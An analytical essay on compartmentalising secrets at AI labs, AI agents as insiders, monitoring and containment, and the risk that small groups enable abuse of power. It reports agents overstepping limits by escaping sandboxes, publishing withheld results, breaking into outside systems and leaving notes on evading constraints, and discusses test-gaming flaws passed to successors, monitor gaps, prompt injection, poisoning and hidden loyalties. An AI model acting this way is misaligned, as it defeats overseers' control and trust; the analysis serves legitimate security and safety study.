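Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND offer the most detailed plan for dividing up an AI lab's secrets, with five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. At the lowest level, any employee can still read any team's designs. At the highest, researchers work in isolated buildings, may have to live on site, and don't know who works on the other secret projects.

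The plan extends RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. A lab can choose different levels of security for its weights and its insights. For example, if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights, it could protect those against state agencies and its insights only against opportunistic hackers.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person in San Francisco and ten by sending in answers. They judged whether attackers of each capacity could carry out each kind of attack, and whether particular defences would stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the scores for attacks and defences in what they call a gap analysis. A large gap in the attackers' favour meant that a level was too weak. The researchers also interviewed eight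 experts, read about past thefts of trade secrets, and asked for comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The final list has 44 ways of stealing insights, 38 of which came from the report on weights. Most of the six new ones work because an insight can be very small. A spy can read a screen over someone's shoulder, film a whiteboard through a window, hide a recorder in a meeting room, coax information out of a researcher in conversation or approach a former employee. The sixth is the poisoning attack that makes a model leak secrets when its input contains a trigger.

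Most of the participants were security specialists. Only two are listed under other fields, one under AI research and one under AI safety, so the group probably knew more about how spies work than about how much each defence would slow research.

### What changes at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical lab whose training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on another team selecting training data, needs to know how the recipe performs with different kinds of data.

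| Insight security level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains by taking over her account | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe | Every team's designs | Secure logins, encrypted messages |
| 2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's designs and the summary | Security training, formal exit procedures for leavers |
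| 3 | A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the method and sends it through a logged channel | The same, but requests to several teams set off an alert | Codewords, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment, background screening, no personal devices |
| 4 | Two members of the training team approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | The same, and even control of all her team's servers doesn't unlock the training team's data | Travel limits, remote work only from approved places, searches at the exit |
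| 5 | Administrators who can't read the technical content pass on her request, and a summary comes back by hand on a storage device | Nothing from the training team except that summary | Government-standard vetting, shielded buildings, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 take little effort, and many labs probably meet them already. At level 3, compartments become formal, with lists of members and software that enforces the boundaries. Security-conscious defence contractors already work much like this. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab operates from day to day and might require government help.

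At level 5, an attacker has to breach each compartment separately. A foreign agency that recruited Dr Chen would learn what her team knows, but it would need another recruit or a break-in to get the training recipe.

From level 2 upwards, the protection depends on the summary. Somebody has to tell Dr Chen enough to choose her data without giving away the method, which may be impossible if the method is simple. If she learns that the recipe does best when long documents come late in training, she may be able to guess the rest.

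The experts agreed that labs need compartments and that insiders are among the greatest risks. They also agreed on most of what belongs in the two lowest levels. They disagreed about physical security. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. The recorder found at OpenAI in September 2026 partly supports the intelligence experts' view. Soundproof walls wouldn't have stopped a device inside the room, but level 4's ban on outside devices, with checks at the door, might have.

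The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research. People on both sides accepted that strong security was necessary against some attackers and would be expensive. They differed on whether a lab's insights were valuable enough to justify the cost, a question that a panel of security experts can't settle.

A lab can't move up the levels quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, building and accrediting the facilities for level 5 can take years. But Dean expects a lab that has already cut its insiders to about 100 to need only another three to six months, mostly because superhuman AI would handle surveillance and security decisions. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that labs should begin early because a sudden crackdown would slow research much more than gradual tightening.

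### A lab of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers and very capable agents divides its staff into three groups. The numbers are invented to help show what such a lab would gain and lose.

| Group | What they can access | What one dishonest member could take | What becomes slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: 60 people | Model weights and the full training settings | The settings, and the weights too if limits on copying fail | Reviewing training runs and solving problems that involve several compartments |
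| Compartment researchers: 140 people in seven groups of 20 | The designs in their own compartment | One part of the lab's methods | Combining their work with another group's |
| Requesters: 800 people | The results of work they ask agents to do, in plain language | Their own ideas and the knowledge of which ones worked | Finding out why an experiment failed |

The core is the most attractive target because the full training settings show how all seven groups' designs fit together. At Dean's starting rate of 0.5 per cent, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 60 is compromised, compared with over 99 per cent when all 1,000 researchers had this access.

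Eighty people know each compartment's designs, counting its own 20 members and the 60 people in the core. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is 33 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if the core didn't know the designs, so most of the risk to each compartment comes from the core.

The lab could therefore divide the core group too. Under trust displacement, agents would run the servers, and the engineers responsible for the weights would never need to open the training settings.

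This lab has either 60 or 200 insiders, depending on how finely it divides its designs. Dean counts anyone with access to more than 10 per cent of the most useful recent secrets. If the seven compartments are equally valuable, each member has access to about 14 per cent, so all 140 count as insiders. If the lab split the same people into ten groups of 14, each would have access to exactly 10 per cent and none would count. A lab could therefore report cutting its insiders from 200 to 60 after only redrawing the boundaries between teams.

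The requesters can't copy the weights or read the code, but they would still learn some secrets. A researcher who asks an agent to test a new way of ordering the training data, and hears that it cuts costs by 5 per cent, has learned an algorithmic insight. A rival could also pay a requester to submit the rival's own ideas, to find out which ones work at a scale it can't afford. Negative results are worth stealing too, because they save a competitor from repeating failed experiments.

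The lab could tell requesters only whether an experiment met its target, but they would learn much less from each one. It could instead have them set goals, such as "make training cheaper", and leave the methods to the agents. That would keep the insights from the requesters, but it would waste the ideas of 800 researchers.

The lab could also physically separate requesters from the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. This would make the weights much harder for requesters to reach, but the site would still have to send out answers, and an answer of a few sentences can contain an insight.

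### What the lab would lose

Debugging would become much harder. Suppose a training run becomes unstable because a new data filter interacts badly with a new optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. The data and optimiser groups would each find nothing wrong with their own component, and only the core could look at both. Seven compartments form 21 pairs, and any pair can produce a problem like this.

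The core could soon be overwhelmed. Suppose each requester has one problem a week that agents can't solve and that takes a person an hour. If half of these problems each involve only one compartment, each compartment researcher would spend about three hours a week on them. The other half would go to the core and take nearly seven hours of each member's week. The core's 60 members would also have to set the lab's research direction.

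Researchers would also make fewer chance discoveries. If all 1,000 researchers can talk freely, 499,500 pairs could compare designs. In the divided lab, about 11,500 pairs (2.3 per cent) could, even if the core can talk to every compartment. Most of the excluded pairs would never have talked or would have learned nothing useful, but a lab can't tell in advance which pairs are the exceptions.

Groups would duplicate some of each other's work. One could spend weeks on an idea that another had already ruled out. Agents reduce the human labour this wastes, but the duplicated experiments still use chips.

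The lab would find it harder to recruit for every role. Requesters would learn little that helped them in their next job. The people with access would have to follow rules such as those at level 4, which require them to have their publications reviewed and to report personal relationships. The lab would also struggle to replace core members who left, because 800 of its researchers would have no experience with the designs.

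Safety researchers might lose much of their access to the systems they study. Those who examine a model's internals need its weights, and those explaining a strange behaviour may need to know how the lab trained it. As requesters, they could query the model, but they would have to rely on what the training team told them about everything else.

*Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The recommendation is about outside evaluators, but the argument applies equally to a lab's own safety staff. Adding ten safety researchers to the core would raise the chance of a compromised member from 26 to 30 per cent. That seems a reasonable risk to take to have people who can check the model independently.

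### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known attempt to compartmentalise research on a large scale. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told workers only what they needed to know and let them discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Scientists, who were used to exchanging ideas, rebelled. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought them essential for solving difficult problems.

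This openness applied only to the leading scientists and only inside the laboratory's fence. Employees could travel no more than 100 miles from Los Alamos, and only once a month. Counterintelligence officers eavesdropped at the Santa Fe hotels and bars that employees visited.

Even so, the project had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is not many for a workforce of well over 100,000, and most people on the project never learned what they were building. The worst leaks came from insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Compartmentalisation worked well against leaks by ordinary workers, but much less well against leaks by the scientists who were exempt from it.

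Nobody can say how much the secrecy slowed the project, because there was no open version to compare it with. But compartments don't rule out fast research. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that Los Alamos designed and built the weapons almost from scratch in less than three years. Groves also told staff to telephone him directly if they thought anything would delay the work by as much as a day.

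The physicist Richard Feynman later described a delay he blamed on secrecy. A group of young army engineers at Los Alamos ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and took nine months to solve three problems. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months. Practice must have helped too, but it's hard to believe that practice alone explains a ninefold increase in speed.

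Feynman also recalled a danger that secrecy had created at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The staff didn't know that a fairly small amount of enriched uranium in water could start a chain reaction, so they planned to store it unsafely. Los Alamos scientists noticed the problem on a visit and had to persuade the army to let them explain it. An AI lab could run a similar risk if the people testing a model didn't know about a change in its training that made their tests unreliable.

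Goldberg writes that Groves understood the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many components. Much of the rest was building and running factories, which people could do without knowing what the factories were for. The 200 people in the illustrative lab's core and compartments are more like the scientists at Los Alamos, for whom Groves accepted an exception.

### Do agents make compartments cheaper?

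At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar staff from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, because people can't forget a method when they change teams. Staff might also have to wait through a cooling-off period before they transfer. The paper considers this rule especially hard on AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

A lab can move an agent from one compartment to another if it deletes the agent's memory in between. It can also run a separate copy of the same model for each compartment and give each copy only that compartment's files. The lab doesn't have to hire different experts for every compartment, and rival companies can't hire its agents away.

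This works only if the secrets are in the files and not in the model. A lab might want to train its agents on all its research records to make them better researchers. But every copy would then contain some information about every compartment, and deleting a conversation wouldn't remove it. Fortune (2026) describes the same problem at intelligence agencies, where an assistant trained on secret files could reveal them in response to the right prompt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restrict the use of sensitive insights as training data from level 2.

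Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that keeping secrets in files helps only if the agent's search function enforces the access rules. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions could make GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, leak source code and passwords from users' private repositories.

Strict confinement would make agents less useful. The nine agents in Anthropic's safety experiment shared their results with one another, which agents in separate compartments couldn't do. Deleting an agent's memory also deletes what it learned from failed experiments, unless it leaves notes for the next agent. Those notes can stay inside the compartment, but an agent looking for the cause of the unstable training run would still need to see both the data filter and the optimiser.

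The lab could start a temporary agent for such a problem. It would give the agent read access to the two compartments, ask it one question, check the answer and delete the agent's memory. The answer would be like the summary Dr Chen receives, except that an agent would write it in minutes. Nobody would have to learn both designs, and the lab would avoid a permanent agent that can read everything.

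Someone still has to check that the answer doesn't reveal too much, and only a person who knows both designs can do that reliably. In the illustrative lab, that means a member of the core. The core remains a bottleneck if it checks every answer, but another agent doing the checking would also need access to both compartments.

The lab would also have to decide whether to keep the temporary agent's records. Keeping them creates a file that contains secrets from both compartments and that investigators will need to access, but if the lab deletes them, nobody can later find out what the agent passed on. The lab could compromise by encrypting the records and requiring two members of the core to open them together. With 21 pairs of compartments and frequent problems between them, the records could eventually cover most of the lab's designs.

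## Do AI agents become the new privileged insiders?

When a lab takes a dangerous permission away from its staff and gives it to AI agents, the agents become insiders. They may also far outnumber the people who held the permission before. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, which works out to nearly six agents per employee.

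Many of those agents are presumably copies of the same few models, so they aren't 30,000 separate risks. But copies share the same flaws, whereas human colleagues mostly don't. Labs worry mainly that a human insider will steal something. An agent could steal for someone who had tricked it, but it could also break rules to finish a task or spoil research that people rely on.

### Why agents may need employees' access

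In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris distinguishes security against outsiders from security against insiders. Facebook, for example, has to make sure that nothing a user types into a post lets them read a stranger's messages. It has too many users to watch, so it relies on code that enforces the rule whatever they do. Its engineers can't work under such fixed rules because their job is to change that code, so the company relies on other people to review their changes and approve sensitive commands.

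Security staff at AI companies often told Shlegeris that they would treat agents much like outsiders, giving them a small, locked-down set of tools. He expects this to fail because an agent that does a researcher's job will need a researcher's access. For example, an agent that has to fix an unstable training run may need to read the code, data and logs and restart jobs on the cluster. It is hard to write a fixed rule that allows repairs but blocks sabotage when both are edits to the same file. Agents would then be hard to secure because they would have access as broad as employees' and their numbers would be closer to those of users. Shlegeris wasn't sure that agents would need so much access, and thought it very important to find out.

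One reader of his post described how a lab might avoid giving agents broad access. Some agents would write code in a test environment, others would review it, and others would guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. That reader doubted that labs would do this, because an agent that does the whole job is cheaper and probably works better. Another replied that human programmers would also work faster with full control of a company's live systems, but most companies still don't allow it. A third guessed that a lab could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit with no more than 20 per cent of the access.

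Agents make such divisions easier because they can handle tedious steps. An agent can request access to one file at a time and lose that access when the task ends, provided it has its own account rather than using a researcher's.

### Human and AI insiders compared

| | Human insiders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Dean estimates 2,000 at the leading lab in late 2026 | About 30,000 at work at once at Anthropic |
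| Speed | Slow enough for a colleague to step in | About one action every 80 seconds each, day and night |
| Independence | One person's betrayal says little about a colleague's | Copies of a model share its weaknesses |
| Bribery and manipulation | Money, beliefs and threats can work | Money and threats to relatives have no hold, but misleading text can work |
| Logging | A lab can log commands but not memories or private talk | A lab can record every message and action, if agents can't alter the record |
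| Copying | Impossible | The lab can start thousands of copies, and so can anyone who steals the weights |
| Removal | A dismissed employee keeps what they know | The lab can stop an agent and delete its memory, but other copies keep the flaw |

The speed figure comes from the more than one billion decisions Anthropic's agents made in August, assuming 30,000 of them worked around the clock.

Independence matters most for the argument about group size. Suppose each insider has a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, Dean's starting rate. If 30,000 agents failed independently, about 150 would be compromised at any time, and the other 29,850 could watch them. If they all shared one flaw, there would be a 0.5 per cent chance that all of them were compromised, and otherwise none would be. The average is 150 in both cases, but the shared flaw could leave the lab with no sound agents to check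 the others.

Real agents fall somewhere in between, because copies with different instructions and information behave differently. Still, a second approval protects a lab much less when it comes from the same model as the first. One of Shlegeris's readers compared this to an accountant and an electrician, who would struggle to agree on a scheme to cheat their client but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. A lab could use a rival's model as the reviewer, but it would have to show that model its secrets. It could more easily run an older model of its own or an openly available one, though that reviewer would be less capable.

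Shared flaws also make it more disruptive to remove an AI agent that misbehaves. A company that fires one of its 100 programmers for repeatedly releasing insecure code loses 1 per cent of its team. If one of 100 copies of a model keeps releasing insecure code, the company has to restrict or retrain all 100.

Agents have their clearest advantage over people in resisting bribery, which the small group is largely meant to prevent. But a foreign agency could plant instructions in a document that an agent will read. As with an AI administrator, it could also work through an employee who is allowed to give the agent orders. Transformer describes a malicious employee who gets a well-behaved model to hand over its own weights. The lab would then have to treat everyone who can instruct such an agent as a possible route to the weights, even if they hold no dangerous permissions themselves.

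### What agents did in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model built for long tasks. Staff had told the model to keep some test results private, but it found a way onto the internet and published them on GitHub, Transformer reported. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that tests before deployment had missed failures of this kind, and explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company restored limited access after it added new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

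The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed a day later, happened during a test of hacking ability. The agents set up unauthorised communication channels. Hugging Face hosted the answers to the test, among many other things.

In September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to be offline, and contacted an outside chatbot, Business Standard reported. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours afterwards. At the average pace of Anthropic's agents, one agent would take about 110 further actions in two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

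In several incidents over the same months, models broke into outside systems while trying to complete their training tasks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). A lab can therefore suffer a serious breach even if no agent is hostile and no foreign state is involved.

The incidents also show a limit of counting who holds each permission. OpenAI hadn't given its agents access to the internet or to Hugging Face in the September run, but they obtained both. A list of the permissions a lab has granted is a fair guide to what most people there can do, but a capable agent may be able to reach much more than its list includes.

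The models in the Hugging Face and September cases were being tested or trained, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary research. The GitHub case came from internal use, which makes it better evidence about agents as colleagues. Companies also decide which incidents to publish, and OpenAI took at least ten weeks to publish the GitHub case, so outsiders cannot calculate how often agents exceed their permissions. The British government's AI Security Institute concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear while a model is still in development.

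### How much of their work do people see?

Anthropic checks its agents' work twice. One AI system screens each action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, though some of those blocks were probably false alarms. Another system later reads transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

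Pistillo and colleagues used these rates to estimate that people read at most one transcript in a million. About 100,000 flags a week amount to two per thousand transcripts if the agents produce 50 million transcripts a week, or one per thousand if they produce 100 million. People read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. OpenAI's disclosures imply that its monitors escalate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts of coding agents. That rate is far higher than one in a million, but people don't necessarily read every escalated transcript, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

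Such low rates are unavoidable at this scale. If people spent ten seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers, more than three times its workforce. Giving that many people access to the agents' records would also defeat the purpose of keeping access to a small group.

Whether the monitors pick out the right 50 cases matters more. Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts never find out what the monitors miss. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contained a kind of sabotage the monitors can't detect. The agents would produce at least 5,000 such transcripts a week, and the reviewers would see none of them. Reading 50 random transcripts a week instead would turn up one about every four years.

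A lab can learn more by planting known flaws and seeing which get caught. Apollo Research has done this with monitoring tools at both companies. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers, although Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report one. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

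The monitors also don't cover everything. Anthropic's figures apply only to its most-used internal platform, and the company has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". OpenAI's agents have started work with monitoring switched off. Companies have long dealt with the same problem in human administrators by making sure that the people who run a system can't change the logs of what they did. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend a similar safeguard for agents, storage that lets a lab write each transcript once and never edit it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

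### Flawed agents and their successors

Agents that do AI research help make the next generation of agents. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could pass its flaws on to its successors. They call this a "misalignment cycle".

Suppose an agent has learned to prioritize passing tests over doing the work properly. The lab uses it to score the next model's practice answers. It gives high marks to clever cheating, so the next model learns to cheat. Agents also write many of the tests for that model, which don't check for this kind of cheating. The model passes, and because it is more capable than the old one, the lab assigns it to train its successor.

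All of this could happen without an agent planning it, but Pistillo and colleagues also consider agents that act deliberately, for instance by poisoning training data or approving useless safety experiments that waste computing power. An agent with enough authority could steer the lab towards kinds of model that are harder to monitor. This would be hard to spot because a bad choice of research direction can look like an honest mistake.

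Whether flaws accumulate depends on how often the lab catches them. If the lab has a 50 per cent chance of catching a flaw in each generation of models, the flaw has a 6 per cent chance of surviving four generations. If models get better at hiding flaws, so that the lab's chance falls from 50 per cent to 40, 30 and then 20, the flaw's chance of survival rises to 17 per cent. With ten separate flaws, the chance that at least one survives is 48 per cent in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab's checks need to improve at least as fast as its models.

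There is some evidence that current checks are too weak. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model called Hacker-Opus to be misaligned, and standard tests failed to distinguish it from the company's normal models. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them.

The evidence that agents pass flaws on to their successors is much weaker. Transformer cites a Reuters report that one of OpenAI's internal models left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. That is alarming, but a lab can delete a note once it finds it, whereas a flaw in a model's weights is much harder to find and remove. Pistillo and colleagues cite attempts to hack government websites and other companies as evidence that misaligned agents already act, but such attempts are different from corrupting a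 successor's training. The cycle they describe is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it running from one generation to the next.

A smaller group of insiders would make such a cycle harder to notice. Only people who can read the training data and scoring code have much chance of spotting a problem in them, and the lab would be taking away those people's access.

### OpenAI's containment measures

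The most detailed reply to these worries is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It concedes that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models and describes several layers of protection meant to keep one failure from leading to harm.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Each model works in a sandbox that limits what it can do, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the physical one), on a cluster that OpenAI has cut off from the internet. Models that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI has also reduced its standing privileges, the permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

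OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. After the July break-in, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, Business Standard reported. They also broke out of the virtual machines and found a hidden way to pass messages to one another, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and now monitors for attempts to collaborate. The tests were worth running, but they can't show that no weaknesses remain, and a misaligned model might find an escape route and not report it.

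Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past the barriers. Software looks for warning patterns inside the model, other models read its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents decide whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, and agents in a new incident may behave differently or say less about what they intend. Monitors work best when a model writes out its reasoning, including any plan to cheat.

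A system called Control Room handles the last step, stopping the agent. Every research job needs Control Room's permission each time it requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a job loses access to model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and that all jobs lose access if Control Room fails. No lab could stop a human spy so quickly. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene. If most of the delay in September came from deciding, Control Room would not have shortened it much. It also can't stop a copy of a model that is running on someone else's computers. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

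OpenAI isolates models most strictly during training and testing. Once a model enters internal use, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, IT之家 reports. The company then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, which OpenAI says now covers all internal deployments that use tools. But the agents that would take over employees' permissions are the ones with the fewest barriers around them. Their safety depends largely on alignment, which OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on during training, and on monitors whose failure rate in daily use nobody has published.

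OpenAI could extend the isolation to internal use, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. A lab at RAND's highest security level might house its researchers on site anyway, which is easier with 100 people than with 2,000.

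Even the existing isolation takes many people to maintain. An OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments models train in, InfoCom reports. Each change can open a gap like the one in September. If the lab cut those researchers' access and gave the work to agents, the agents would build and repair the barriers around their own successors.

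## Does a smaller group make abuse of power easier, and what could check it?

A smaller group has fewer people who could steal from the lab, but also fewer who could refuse an improper order or tell an outsider about it. That could make it easier for a leader to misuse a frontier system. If OpenAI handed the upkeep of its training environments to agents, it could lose thousands of people who might act as a check.

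### Why leaders have needed other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this danger in the most detail. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers, a leader no longer needs their cooperation. Forethought describes three routes to power that this would open.

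**AI that is loyal to one person**

Suppose a lab replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers decide that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused. An army could make a similar mistake by buying robots that obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict.

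A model could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. Building a hidden loyalty into a well-known model currently takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. A chief executive whose research staff were all AI agents could order them to do it without any other person knowing. Each generation of models could then build the same loyalty into the next, and an army could eventually buy one of these models. This would work like the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues fear, except that somebody would have started it on purpose.

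As models become more dangerous, labs will let fewer people use them without safeguards. A chief executive may be able to demand an exemption, for example by claiming that monitoring slows their work or creates legal risks. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs. If agents take over those jobs, only senior leaders may still have a reason to use the best models.

The third route looks a lot like the plan for a small group, because a lab that cuts access from 1,000 people to 100 to keep out spies also limits its most powerful tools to fewer people.

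All three routes require AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Hacking is probably the closest to that level, since AI agents broke into several organisations in 2026 without anyone asking them to. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter wouldn't need to control a whole army. But the argument is mostly about future systems, and nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup.

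### How much outsiders would see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could gain this kind of power unnoticed. Governments and researchers have usually judged a lab's progress by its public models and chip purchases. If agents improved the lab's algorithms quickly enough, its best models could pull far ahead without a public release or a new data centre.

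In one example, algorithms initially become three times as efficient each year. If agents raise that to nine times, the lab makes a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold gains multiply to nine. An executive and a few trusted researchers might be the only people who know how capable the newest model is. Ordinary corporate abuse needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but this group could ask the model to do the intermediaries' work.

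Stix and colleagues also describe a version in which nobody plans to seize power. A government might come to rely on a company's AI for advice and running important operations, which would give the company influence that voters had not granted it.

METR has already been able to see how much Anthropic had sped up, largely because it had access to unreleased models. Other outsiders can tell how big a lab is from its spending, but not what its best model can do.

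*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is a 2025 AI Futures Project essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He guessed that labs typically announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear public backlash and competitors.

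Kokotajlo has two objections to this secrecy. First, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system that they believed was safe. Second, if the system were safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to use it, for instance to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions.

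He used to think that openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects China to find out what is happening through spying. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while most members of Congress did not know about it.

That comparison fits a foreign state better than a competitor in the same city. An American company probably spies less than the Soviet Union did, so it could learn something new from an announcement. But Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the systems can do and why the lab considers them safe, which would help a competitor much less than a training method would. He doesn't want labs to publish weights or code.

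### How many people would speak up?

Reducing the number of insiders lowers the risk of theft, but it also lowers the chance that someone will report serious wrongdoing. Suppose each of *n* insiders would report it with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2 per cent, that chance is 13 per cent with 100 people and 67 per cent with 20.

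The table compares this with the chance of a compromised insider at Dean's starting rate of 0.5 per cent. The last column gives the chance that the lab has no compromised insider and at least one person who would report wrongdoing.

| People with access | Nobody would report | At least one is compromised | Lab avoids both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 99% | Under 1% |
| 200 | 2% | 63% | 36% |
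| 100 | 13% | 39% | 53% |
| 80 | 20% | 33% | 54% |
| 50 | 36% | 22% | 49% |
| 20 | 67% | 10% | 30% |

The smaller the group, the lower the risk of theft and the higher the risk that nobody speaks up about an abuse of power. On these figures, the best compromise is about 80 people, which gives the lab only a 54 per cent chance of avoiding both problems.

A lab can improve those odds by changing insiders' behaviour as well as their number. If each insider's chance of reporting rose to 5 per cent, the best size would be about 47 people, with a 72 per cent chance of avoiding both problems. If better vetting instead cut the chance that each person is compromised to 0.1 per cent, the best size would be about 150, with an 82 per cent chance of avoiding both.

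Nobody has measured *q*, and the 2 per cent is only an illustration. The calculation also treats the two problems as equally bad, so someone who worries more about China than about the lab's chief executive would choose a smaller group.

The formula assumes that every insider knows about the wrongdoing, which compartments are meant to prevent. If only 20 of the 100 insiders know, the chance that nobody speaks out is 67 per cent, the same as in a group of 20.

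The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but fear can silence everyone at once. Suppose a lab's staff have an even chance of all being too frightened to report anything, and otherwise each person has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 2 per cent, but the chance that nobody in a group of 100 reports rises from 13 to 51 per cent.

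Choosing the group carefully could increase the risk of abuse. A lab that picks its most loyal employees and watches their contact with outsiders will have fewer spies, but probably also fewer people willing to report the boss.

Agents could in principle replace some of these witnesses. Forethought recommends that models follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty. If 30,000 agents each had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to an order to do so, at least one would almost certainly object. But copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, and a leader who controls its training may be able to train it not to refuse before giving the order.

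### What staff have done so far

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Altman returned. The employees had power over the company, but used it to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise him.

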